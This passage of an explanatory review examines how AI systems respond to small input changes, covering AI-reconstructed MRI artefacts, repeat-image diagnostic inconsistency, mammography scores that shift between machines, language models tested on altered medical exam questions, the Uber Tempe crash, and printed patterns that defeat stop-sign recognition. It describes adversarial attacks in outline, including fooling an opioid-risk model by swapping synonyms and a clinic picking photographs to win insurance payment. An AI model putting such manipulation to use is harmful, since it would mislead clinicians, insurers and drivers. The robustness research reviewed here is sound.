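Other studies of Deep Resolve are more favourable. Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, scanned 26 patients with and without AI and obtained 113 pairs of sequences of the brain, spine and other areas. The average sequence took 54 seconds with AI and 111 seconds without. Three experienced neuroradiologists and one trainee compared each pair without being told which sequence used AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference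 and higher numbers favoured AI, the average overall score was 3.56. For artefacts it was about 3.1, which was not a significant difference.

However, the four readers hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.06 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Lyo and colleagues take this to mean that the two kinds of image were equally good in practice. That is plausible, and one reader described some of the comparisons as "splitting hairs". But a preference score mostly measures how an image looks. The readers saw no clear case in which the AI hid an abnormality, though by the rule of three, finding none in 26 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

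Ruff and colleagues used Deep Resolve Boost for eye socket scans in 25 patients, 17 of whom had a visible abnormality. The accelerated sequences took up to 75% less time. Two neuroradiologists, one with a year's experience and the other with ten, rated the images without knowing how they had been made. Both generally found the edges sharper with AI, but they disagreed about the detail inside tissues. The less experienced reader tended to rate it higher with AI, while the more experienced reader rated it significantly lower in three of four comparisons. Their confidence in detecting lesions did not differ between the methods. Experience may not explain the disagreement, since there were only two readers. If it does, AI images may appeal most to the readers least able to notice missing detail.

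Hakim and colleagues counted artefacts that were absent from the standard scan and found them in 84.8% of sequences. Lyo and colleagues asked which of two images suffered more from artefacts and found no difference, which is possible even if AI adds new artefacts, because standard scans have artefacts of their own. Their readers did notice some artefacts typical of AI, such as vertical bands across the spine, as well as less contrast between grey and white matter in some brain images. Nobody counted how often these occurred, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

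### Lesions that disappeared

Haller et al. published several cases from commercial products. In one, a standard MRI scan showed what were probably tiny metastases in a patient's brain. They seemed to have disappeared at the next scan, which was accelerated with AI, but a later standard scan showed them again. The radiologists had checked that small differences in the position of the images did not explain this. A doctor who saw only the first two scans might have concluded that the cancer was responding to treatment.

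In another patient, scanning roughly five times faster made several small white-matter lesions harder to see. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* also cites a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, in which readers missed five on the accelerated images. They were most likely to miss small, faint lesions. The study's unusual protocol lowered the resolution more than necessary, so readers might have missed fewer with a better one.

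Missing lesions are a greater problem than false ones because nothing prompts a radiologist to look for them. A radiologist who sees an unexpected spot can check for it in neighbouring images and other sequences, which is how Hakim and colleagues ruled out the lesions in their two patients. This check works less well if the hospital accelerates every sequence with the same software, since one weakness could then affect all of them. After switching to the faster scan, hospitals also usually stop making a standard one for comparison.

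Haller et al. still think hallucinations, including disappearing lesions, are probably rare at two- to fourfold acceleration. They also say that nobody has reported the problem with commercial tools under recommended protocols. They may be right, but they describe the subject as poorly investigated, so the lack of reports is weak evidence.

### How little the published studies measure

Fransen and colleagues checked 1,046 companies that exhibited at two large radiology conferences and found 14 AI products for shortening MRI scans. Four of the products had no peer-reviewed article about their clinical performance. For the other ten, the reviewers selected up to three of the most relevant articles per product, 21 in total.

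Nine of those articles mentioned the risk of hallucinations, but none analysed how often they occurred. Four of the articles, or 19%, met the review's standard for evidence on patient outcomes. That standard only required a study to recruit patients in advance and measure diagnostic performance, such as the share of lesions found. The study did not have to follow patients to see whether they received better treatment or lived longer. None of the articles evaluated a product in a prospective group of more than 100 patients. Even if a product made no errors in 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

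Haller et al. collected more studies by asking the manufacturers for them. Of 93 studies with about 12,000 patients in total, 94% rated how the images looked, but only 29% clearly included a separate analysis of small lesions. Asking manufacturers may also have brought in more favourable studies than an independent search would have.

A study that measures only how good AI-generated scans look can miss a decline in how consistently radiologists interpret them. One article in the review by Fransen and colleagues tested software that generates one type of spine image from others instead of scanning for it. Readers rated the quality of the generated images half a point higher on a five-point scale, but agreement between radiologists on whether there was an abnormality fell by about 3%.

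Diagnosing prostate cancer may be the best-studied diagnostic task. Radiologists score prostate scans from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, which helps doctors decide whether to take a biopsy. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies, 13 of which compared these scores between AI-reconstructed and conventional images. Most of the 13 found good agreement or no significant difference. In one prospective study, the score changed in 6% of patients.

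These results are partly reassuring. Radiologists sometimes give different scores to the same conventional scan, so a change in 6% of patients might just be the usual variation. Or AI may have made some scans clearer, since many of the changes moved patients out of the uncertain middle category. Without a biopsy, we can't tell which score was right. The studies of the main type of prostate image had a median of only 46 participants, and Ursprung and colleagues found signs that studies favourable to AI were more likely to be published.

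A reconstruction can also affect a diagnosis without any visible artefact. Haller et al. cite a study of multiple sclerosis in which measured total brain volume was 0.9% lower on AI-accelerated scans than on standard ones, while the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, measured 4% larger. Healthy people lose about 1% of their brain volume a year, so if a hospital changed its software between two scans, the patient could appear to have lost an extra year's worth of brain tissue.

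### Do the artefacts in hospitals come from instability?

There is good evidence that AI-reconstructed scans contain artefacts and sometimes lose details. There is also good evidence that instability can be the cause in the research networks that Antun and colleagues tested, because slight changes to the input changed the output a great deal. The hospital studies instead compared two separate scans, and the images might differ for several reasons besides instability.

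The scan itself may cause these errors, because hospitals change the scanner's settings as well as the software to save time. In one case described by Haller et al., an accelerated scan of the lower back showed a possible tumour inside the spinal canal, but a standard scan a few days later was normal. They suggest that the shorter settings had changed how the fluid around the nerves appeared, so the network may not have caused the error. Lyo and colleagues also point out that AI images are sharper, which makes ordinary artefacts stand out more. If the shortened scan never captured a lesion, the network may leave it out every time, as with the pasted cyst.

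Experiments can separate these causes. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* took a useful step by reconstructing the same raw measurements from breast scans with and without AI, so any difference had to come from the software. The AI reconstructions had less noise and clearer structures. The next step would be to add fresh noise of the scanner's usual strength to those measurements, reconstruct the image, and repeat this a few hundred times. If a false detail appears in only some of the images, the method is unstable at realistic noise levels. A false detail that appears in all of them is more likely to come from missing information or a bias in the network.

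Manufacturers could run this test now. It would need no extra patients and little money, but it would require the raw measurements and the software. Haller et al. note that with products built into the scanner, users often have no access to the data that go into the network.

### What study would show whether diagnoses change?

The evidence on diagnoses is much weaker than the evidence on artefacts. It consists of a few cases of missed metastases, some changed scores, and several small studies that found no difference. It suggests that AI reconstruction rarely changes a diagnosis at moderate acceleration, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 1 in 50 patients from 1 in 5,000.

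A convincing study would scan every patient with both the standard and the AI method in one session, in random order. Radiologists would read the two scans several weeks apart without knowing which method produced each. An independent check, such as a biopsy, surgery or later scans, would establish who had a lesion. The main result would be how many lesions readers found with only one method, and how many of those would have changed the treatment. Some patients should also have two standard scans to measure how much readers disagree even without AI, because only disagreement beyond that level counts against the AI method.

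Such a study would have to be large. Suppose readers miss 2% of lesions only on the AI scan and 1% only on the standard scan. By the usual calculation for paired comparisons, the study would need about 2,300 lesions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one patient in ten has a relevant lesion, researchers would have to scan roughly 23,000 people twice. They could scan fewer by recruiting patients who are already likely to have small lesions and for whom a missing lesion matters most, such as those with multiple sclerosis or cancer that has spread to the brain.

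A cheaper option is to take complete scans from hospital archives, delete some of the measurements and reconstruct the images with AI, as the fastMRI challenge does. The largest prostate study in the review by Ursprung and colleagues, with 306 participants, simulated faster scans in a similar way. This could supply thousands of cases without new scans, but simulations can make a method look better than it is, especially if researchers start from finished images instead of raw measurements. They also don't capture the benefit of patients having less time to move during a fast scan. A large archive study could show which lesions are at risk, and a smaller study with real fast scans could then focus on those.

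## Do diagnostic models change their answer when nothing clinical has changed?

Many diagnostic models do. When researchers photographed the same mole or the same cervix more than once, their models gave conflicting answers in 23% to 30% of cases. Commercial programs that read mammograms give noticeably different scores on different machines. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with such a program worked at least as well as screening without it. A program can be unstable and still work well in screening, because an unstable answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it.

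The diagnostic models discussed here take a finished image or a written description of a patient and name a disease or an action. Any false detail the scanner's software has added is already in the image they receive.

### A motive for fooling the program

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) was an early warning that people might use adversarial examples against medical programs. Attackers could target text as well as images. In the paper's hypothetical example, a program estimates a patient's risk of opioid abuse, and someone might fool it by swapping a few words for well-chosen synonyms.

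The article concentrates on health insurance fraud as a reason to make such changes, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019). For example, an insurer might pay for the removal of a mole only if a program rates the photograph as suspicious. The clinic takes the photograph and earns money from the operation, so it has a motive and an opportunity to alter the picture. It would want the change to be invisible, since the insurer's staff might look at the photograph later. Gilmer and colleagues had found no convincing case of an attacker who needs invisible changes, but a dishonest clinic comes fairly close. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier paper from the article's group, argued that the huge sums in healthcare make medicine unusually exposed.

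Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that such attacks look much like the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes. If the program wrongly rates a dangerous mole as harmless, a doctor who retakes the photograph until the program flags the mole is helping the patient. Slee thought the article's recommendations might therefore do more harm than good. The Berkman Klein Center noted in 2019 that adversarial examples had not yet had much effect outside research.

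### Several photographs of one mole

A diagnostic model's answer can change even when nobody has tampered with the image. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The networks did as well as dermatologists on the usual tests. The researchers then tested them on photographs from a clinic for veterans, where staff often take several pictures of the same lesion in one session. For 24 of 79 lesions (30%), the network classified the lesion as suspicious in one picture and harmless in another. Some of the pictures differed in angle or magnification, but others looked almost the same.

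Rotating or mirroring a single photograph, or changing its brightness or contrast, also changed the answer for 16 of 101 lesions from the same clinic, and for 6.5% to 22% across all the test collections. These alterations don't affect whether a mole is dangerous, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The answers changed even though training had included rotated, brightened and darkened pictures, which is the standard remedy.

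This means that a dishonest clinic in the insurance example could take five photographs and send in the one that gets the operation paid for, without needing any mathematics.

### Borderline scores and big jumps

A model's answer can flip because its score moved slightly across a threshold or because the score jumped. Some flips from small changes are unavoidable in any classifier. In Young and colleagues' tests, the predicted probability of melanoma typically changed by only 0.014, so many of the flips were probably due to small changes.

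Large jumps in a model's score are harder to excuse than small ones. In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) show two pictures of the same precancerous cervix, taken on the same day. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancer), their model scored one picture 0.01 and the other 0.98. They chose the pair as an illustration, but the model gave conflicting answers in 23% of cases overall.

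They traced part of the problem to training, which discourages a classifier from giving scores near 0.5, so uncertain cases tend to get scores near 0 or 1. Their remedy, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, repeats this about 20 times with different selections and averages the results. The table compares models that choose between two answers.

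| Task | Conflicting answers, ordinary model | Conflicting answers, with averaging | Accuracy, ordinary → averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precancer of the cervix | 23% | 13% | 73% → 75% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | 31% | 25% | 81% → 85% |
| Dense breast tissue | 22% | 19% | 84% → 85% |
| Arthritis of the knee | 5% | 2% | 95% → 95% |

The knee figures are the least informative because each knee had only one X-ray, so the researchers mirrored it to make the second image. The eye images included views that were not in the model's training data, which may have led to more conflicts.

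Averaging made the models more stable without reducing their accuracy, so the trade-off between stability and accuracy described earlier doesn't apply to every kind of instability. But the test covered only ordinary repeat images, not worst-case perturbations, and 13% is still a high rate of conflicting answers about precancer.

Other programs have done better. In *Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication*, 32 patients had two CT scans within 15 minutes, and a network's predictions agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). A program that read chest X-rays was less consistent. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?* reports ten cases where it found a lung tumour on some of the patient's X-rays and missed it on others. In five of them the tumour overlapped with structures such as the collarbone, so the patient's position may have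 mattered.

*Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images* reports that when researchers analysed the same stored images twice, the program gave the same classification for 391 of 398. The software alone therefore accounts for little variation, though it is a bit odd that there was any.

### One artificial breast, five exposures

These were mostly research models. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) tested Transpara, a commercial program that looks for cancer in mammograms. They used a phantom, an artificial breast that looks realistic on an X-ray, with a lump inside that radiologists considered highly suspicious. A phantom suits this question because it does not breathe, move or age.

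They exposed it five times at each setting. At normal clinical settings, Transpara found the lump every time but scored it anywhere from 33 to 56 out of 100 (average 42, standard deviation 9). At half that exposure, the scores ranged from 36 to 63.

Suppose a clinic acted on any score of 50 or more, and that the scores follow a bell curve. A score of 50 is (50 − 42)/9 ≈ 0.89 standard deviations above the average, so about 19% of exposures would reach it. Two exposures would then lead to different decisions with a probability of

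2 × 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 0.31.

If the average were 70 instead, the same spread would produce conflicting decisions less than 3% of the time. Noise in the score is therefore most likely to change the decision for patients whose scores are close to the threshold.

Alström and colleagues did not know whether the program or something in their own set-up caused the spread. Transpara normally combines four views of two real breasts, and a phantom may be unlike anything in its training data. Clinics also do not use the score for a single region to sort women into risk groups. Repeating the experiment with real patients would be difficult because it would mean giving each woman five doses of X-rays just to test software.

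### When the hospital buys another machine

Changing the scanner can shift all the scores in one direction. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. With the same threshold for every mammogram, the program flagged 23.5% of those from Siemens machines, 22.7% of those from GE machines and only 5.0% of those from Philips machines.

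Each machine scanned different women, which could explain some of the gap but seems unlikely to explain much of it. After adjusting for age, breast density, family history and other differences, the average score on the Philips machine was still about 10 points lower. The AI's manufacturer had told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Because of the low scores, the program on its own would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens images. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine reduced the number missed from 12 to 8, so the threshold was only part of the problem.

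In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Google's program in Britain. On 115,973 old mammograms, it detected 54.1% of cancers, including those diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. But it flagged 10.9% of women for recall when their images came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for an older Hologic machine.

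The team then ran the program live at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. In the first weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, about two to three times as many as the first human reader. After the team changed the threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The program had not become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In both the old data and the live test, it gave a randomly chosen breast with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen one without cancer about 98% of the time.

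This kind of shift is easier to manage than the unstable cervix score. A hospital can notice that recalls have doubled and reset the threshold, but no threshold helps if the same patient scores 0.01 and then 0.98. Someone has to monitor the recall rate, though, and Kelly and colleagues found that it varied so much from week to week that a gradual shift would be hard to spot.

### Are radiologists any steadier?

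Doctors aren't perfectly consistent, so it would be unfair to expect a program to be. For example, radiologists judge breast density by eye, and it affects who gets extra tests. Two radiologists looking at the same mammograms can disagree about density in up to 32.4% of cases, according to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*.

*Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care* compared breast density ratings by a program and by radiologists for 61,177 American women who had at least three mammograms. The program put 81.0% of the women in the same category every time, while radiologists did so for 56.8%. Density can change over the years, so ratings that went both up and down are better evidence of inconsistency. This happened to 4.9% of women with the program and 15.3% with the radiologists. Part of the radiologists' variation may come from different people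 reading different years, but patients still receive the inconsistent ratings.

The program was clearly steadier on this task, though judging density is simpler than judging whether a spot is cancer. Still, a 20% or 30% rate of conflicting answers should be compared with the rate for doctors shown the same pairs of images. Young and colleagues' repeat-photograph test, for one, did not include that comparison.

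### Exam questions with one option changed

Language models have passed medical exams with very high marks, and several groups have tested whether they still score as well after small changes to the questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the clinical content unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions.

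| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues took the drops as a sign that the models partly recognise familiar answers instead of reasoning to them. That is a reasonable reading, but the change also makes the questions harder, because choosing "none of the others" requires being sure that every other option is wrong, not just picking the best one. The study did not test any doctors, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from this added difficulty. The figures are also rough because there were only 68 questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

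The two models that lost least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. That suggests the weakness is not a fixed property of language models.

### Images that should matter and don't

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested models that read both images and text. It used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With the images removed, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, where guessing would give 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about the same. GPT-4o got only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor should when the image is missing.

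Shuffling the answer options is a cleaner test of instability because it changes nothing of substance. After shuffling, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the picture but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with it. Shuffling therefore did no visible harm to the overall score when the model had all the information, which is the situation that matters for patients. The abstract's statement that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes" sounds more alarming than this result.

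The overall score can hide changes in individual answers, though. A rise from 66.3% to 70.9% means eight more correct answers out of 175. Eight answers could have changed from wrong to right, or 28 could have changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but only the first would be reassuring. Measuring instability therefore requires counting the answers that changed.

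In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in 40 questions with one that pointed to a different option, so the correct answer changed while the text stayed the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some of the new pictures may have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge. But a model that keeps its old answer when the picture shows a different disease is too stable, and a hospital that tested only for unwanted changes would miss this fault.

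Unlike multiple-choice questions, real patients' messages contain typing errors, omissions and leading questions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how people and language models make decisions when a case changes but its clinical content does not. It builds on work by Gourabathina and colleagues on how non-clinical information affects models' decisions. Patients should get the same account of the evidence whether they hope a treatment works or doubt it. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines whether the answer depends on how the patient frames the question.

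It is unclear how far these findings apply to the newest models. Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and the strongest models in Gu and colleagues' study also date from that year. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better on their tests. A more recent study of one narrow task is fairly encouraging. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, a general-purpose model estimated the amount of fluid around the lungs from X-rays. Its repeat estimates scored 0.99 for agreement within a session and 0.88 between sessions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two radiologists who repeated their own estimates scored 0.87 and 0.91.

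### What happened to 106,000 women in Sweden

The best evidence from clinical use comes from the MASAI trial, which tested the AI program Transpara in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

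The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These include the cancers that screening missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

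In the breast cancer screening trial, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial therefore doesn't quite show that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, as headlines said. It was designed to show that the AI group did not do much worse, defined as 20% more interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the program passed, though not by a wide margin. The higher share of cancers found is stronger evidence in its favour. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

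The trial team in Sweden did not X-ray anyone twice to compare scores, so Transpara may well have been as erratic there as it was with the phantom. If it was, the trial's results already include the effects of those errors, and there was still a benefit. That is a strong point in favor of the view that only the whole system matters.

The trial's design helps explain this. If a score wrongly dropped from 10 to 7, the woman lost her second reader, but a radiologist still looked at her mammogram. In Blum and colleagues' simulation, where the program decided alone, a low score on a Philips image meant a missed cancer. How dangerous the same instability is therefore depends on what a clinic's staff let the program decide.

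The MASAI result also comes from a particular version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), whereas Alström and colleagues tested version 2.1.0. The newer version may be better, but the MASAI trial can't prove it.

### Does the radiologist notice?

A human reader is a good safeguard only if the reader would have reached the right answer without the model and sticks to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

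In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI program. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped much less than one would hope, as very experienced radiologists still fell from about 82% to 46%. However, this was a laboratory exercise, and picking a neighbouring category is a smaller mistake than missing a cancer.

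Skin cancer seems to be similar. Young and colleagues cite research in which faulty AI misled even expert doctors, and in which people relied on a program more when it seemed confident. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy here. The stated confidence of Young and colleagues' own network implied that it would be right on 90.7% of the veterans' photographs, but it was right on only 77.2%. The cervix model was almost certain both times, even though it gave opposite answers.

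A radiologist also has no easy way to see that a score is unstable. The screen shows one number, so a 33 and a 56 look equally reliable, and nobody sees the other four exposures. Scores also vary between machines. In the Swiss data, the median score for a confirmed cancer was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who had learned what scores mean on the Siemens could find a 28 on the Philips reassuring.

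MASAI suggests that these effects did not outweigh the program's help in that setting, since the radiologists who used it found more cancers overall. It does not show how often a radiologist accepted a bad score or would have done better without the program.

### Authorised devices and harm to patients

By the middle of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices had passed 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology. The devices range from programs that measure an organ to programs that flag a possible stroke, so the total is a poor guide to how many could hurt someone by changing their answer. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues recommended that regulators check such devices for resistance to attacks. Two years later, Young and colleagues wrote that regulators had approved AI tools without any reports of tests like theirs, which used repeat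 photographs and rotated images.

None of the studies described here traced an injury to an unstable answer, and hardly any could have, because most ran the program on old images or kept its output out of patient care. MASAI counted missed cancers but did not investigate why each one was missed.

Suppose a program gives a mammogram a low score, the radiologist clears the woman, and she turns out to have cancer a year later. To find out whether instability caused the miss, an investigator would need the original image and the exact version of the software. If the score stays low when the investigator shifts or brightens the image slightly, the program was consistently wrong and instability was not the cause. If the score varies widely, instability is a plausible cause, but the investigator still has to work out whether the radiologist would have recalled the woman after seeing a higher score.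 Screening programmes already store mammograms and record interval cancers, so they could retest the software on altered images for every cancer they miss.

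## Do small changes in the scene make self-driving cars fail?

Small changes in the scene can make self-driving cars fail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software repeatedly changed how it classified her. Researchers have also found a production car that misses a stop sign with certain patterns printed on it. But the same patterns didn't affect most of the cars they tested, and some of the best-documented faults in today's driverless taxis are bad responses to things the car has detected correctly. Waymo's taxis also have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so any remaining instability in their networks rarely leads to an injury.

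### From the sensors to the brakes

A driving system works in stages, and a small change in the input can grow or shrink at each of them. The Uber car is a good example because investigators published an unusually full description of it, in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.) The car's software repeated these steps many times a second:

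1. Collect measurements from a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras.
2. Detect objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. Track each object by linking its successive positions, which gives its speed and direction.
4. Predict the object's path from its tracking history and from a goal that depends on its label. A vehicle, for example, normally has the goal of following its lane.
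5. Change the car's speed or steering if the predicted path crosses its own.

Tracking usually makes the system steadier. Suppose it measures a person's position ten times a second, with a random error of about 30 centimetres each time. Two successive measurements give the person's speed to within about 4.2 metres per second, which is too imprecise to be useful because people walk at about 1.4 metres per second. Fitting a line through ten measurements reduces the error to about 0.33 metres per second, so after a second the system can detect that the person is walking and in which direction.

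A small change in a borderline score can flip an object's label, and everything later in the chain that depends on that label can then change too. The planning stage also uses thresholds to decide whether an object counts as being in the car's path. Some newer systems merge several stages into one network, which makes it harder to find where an error began.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber car was approaching at about 45 miles per hour, driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. It detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

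| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
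| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's tracking history when it predicted a new path. It treated the object as if it had just appeared, so it could not detect that the object had been moving steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds. Changes in classification therefore cancelled the averaging over time that should have protected the path prediction.

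The software could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, and it could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. So the car had roughly 3.5 seconds between first detecting the woman and the last moment it could have braked in time to stop before reaching her, and the labels kept changing for most of that time.

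From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, though, the label stayed "bicycle", and the software wrongly predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane. According to the NTSB, the designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. If the software had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, it might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but it never labelled her one. A steady label of "vehicle" would probably not have saved her, since the software expected vehicles to follow their lane.

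The planning software also had a dangerous threshold. If the hardest permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the car braked that hard. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. Recognising a hazard a fraction of a second later could therefore switch the car from one of its strongest responses to one of its weakest. Better image recognition would not remove this instability.

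### The other causes of the Tempe crash

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it struck the woman.

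The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The braking would have started only 1.4 seconds before impact, but slowing the car would usually have given her time to get across.

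The last safeguard was the operator, who spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards a mobile phone, including about five of the final six seconds. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak operator supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

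The flickering label is only part of the explanation for the pedestrian's death. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so a long driving record may be poor evidence of how a car will handle a rare situation. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes. This makes a label change less harmful, though no less likely, and is probably easier to achieve than a classifier whose labels never flip.

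### Altered stop signs

The Tempe labels changed without any interference. Most research on driving instead concerns deliberate changes. In the best-known experiment, also from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. But the classifier was their own research network, it received pictures already cropped to the sign, and its output did not control a car.

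In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024; presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025) tested whether such results hold for cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, giving five functions to test. For each function, the researchers tried six printed patterns based on three published methods, and drove towards the sign three times with each pattern. A pattern succeeded if the sign did not appear on the driver's display when it should have.

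Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. Both defeated the stop-sign recognition of the same car, which still recognised 25 mph signs with any of the patterns on them. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested research models. Against that car's stop-sign recognition, however, the two successful patterns had higher success rates than the original papers reported.

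Printing a published pattern and sticking it on a random sign would usually have no effect. But the low average success rate offers little reassurance to an owner of the vulnerable car or to its manufacturer, whom Wang and colleagues informed.

The zero success rates are also uncertain, because a pattern that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one case in 20. Three failed attempts therefore do not prove that a function is safe. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park and did not have access to the cars' software. Rain, higher speed or a better-informed attacker might change the results in either direction.

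### Why remembering a sign helps

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They held up a sign in front of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

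This makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a pattern hides the sign with probability p each time. If the chances are independent, the pattern succeeds only if it works every time, which has a probability of

pⁿ.

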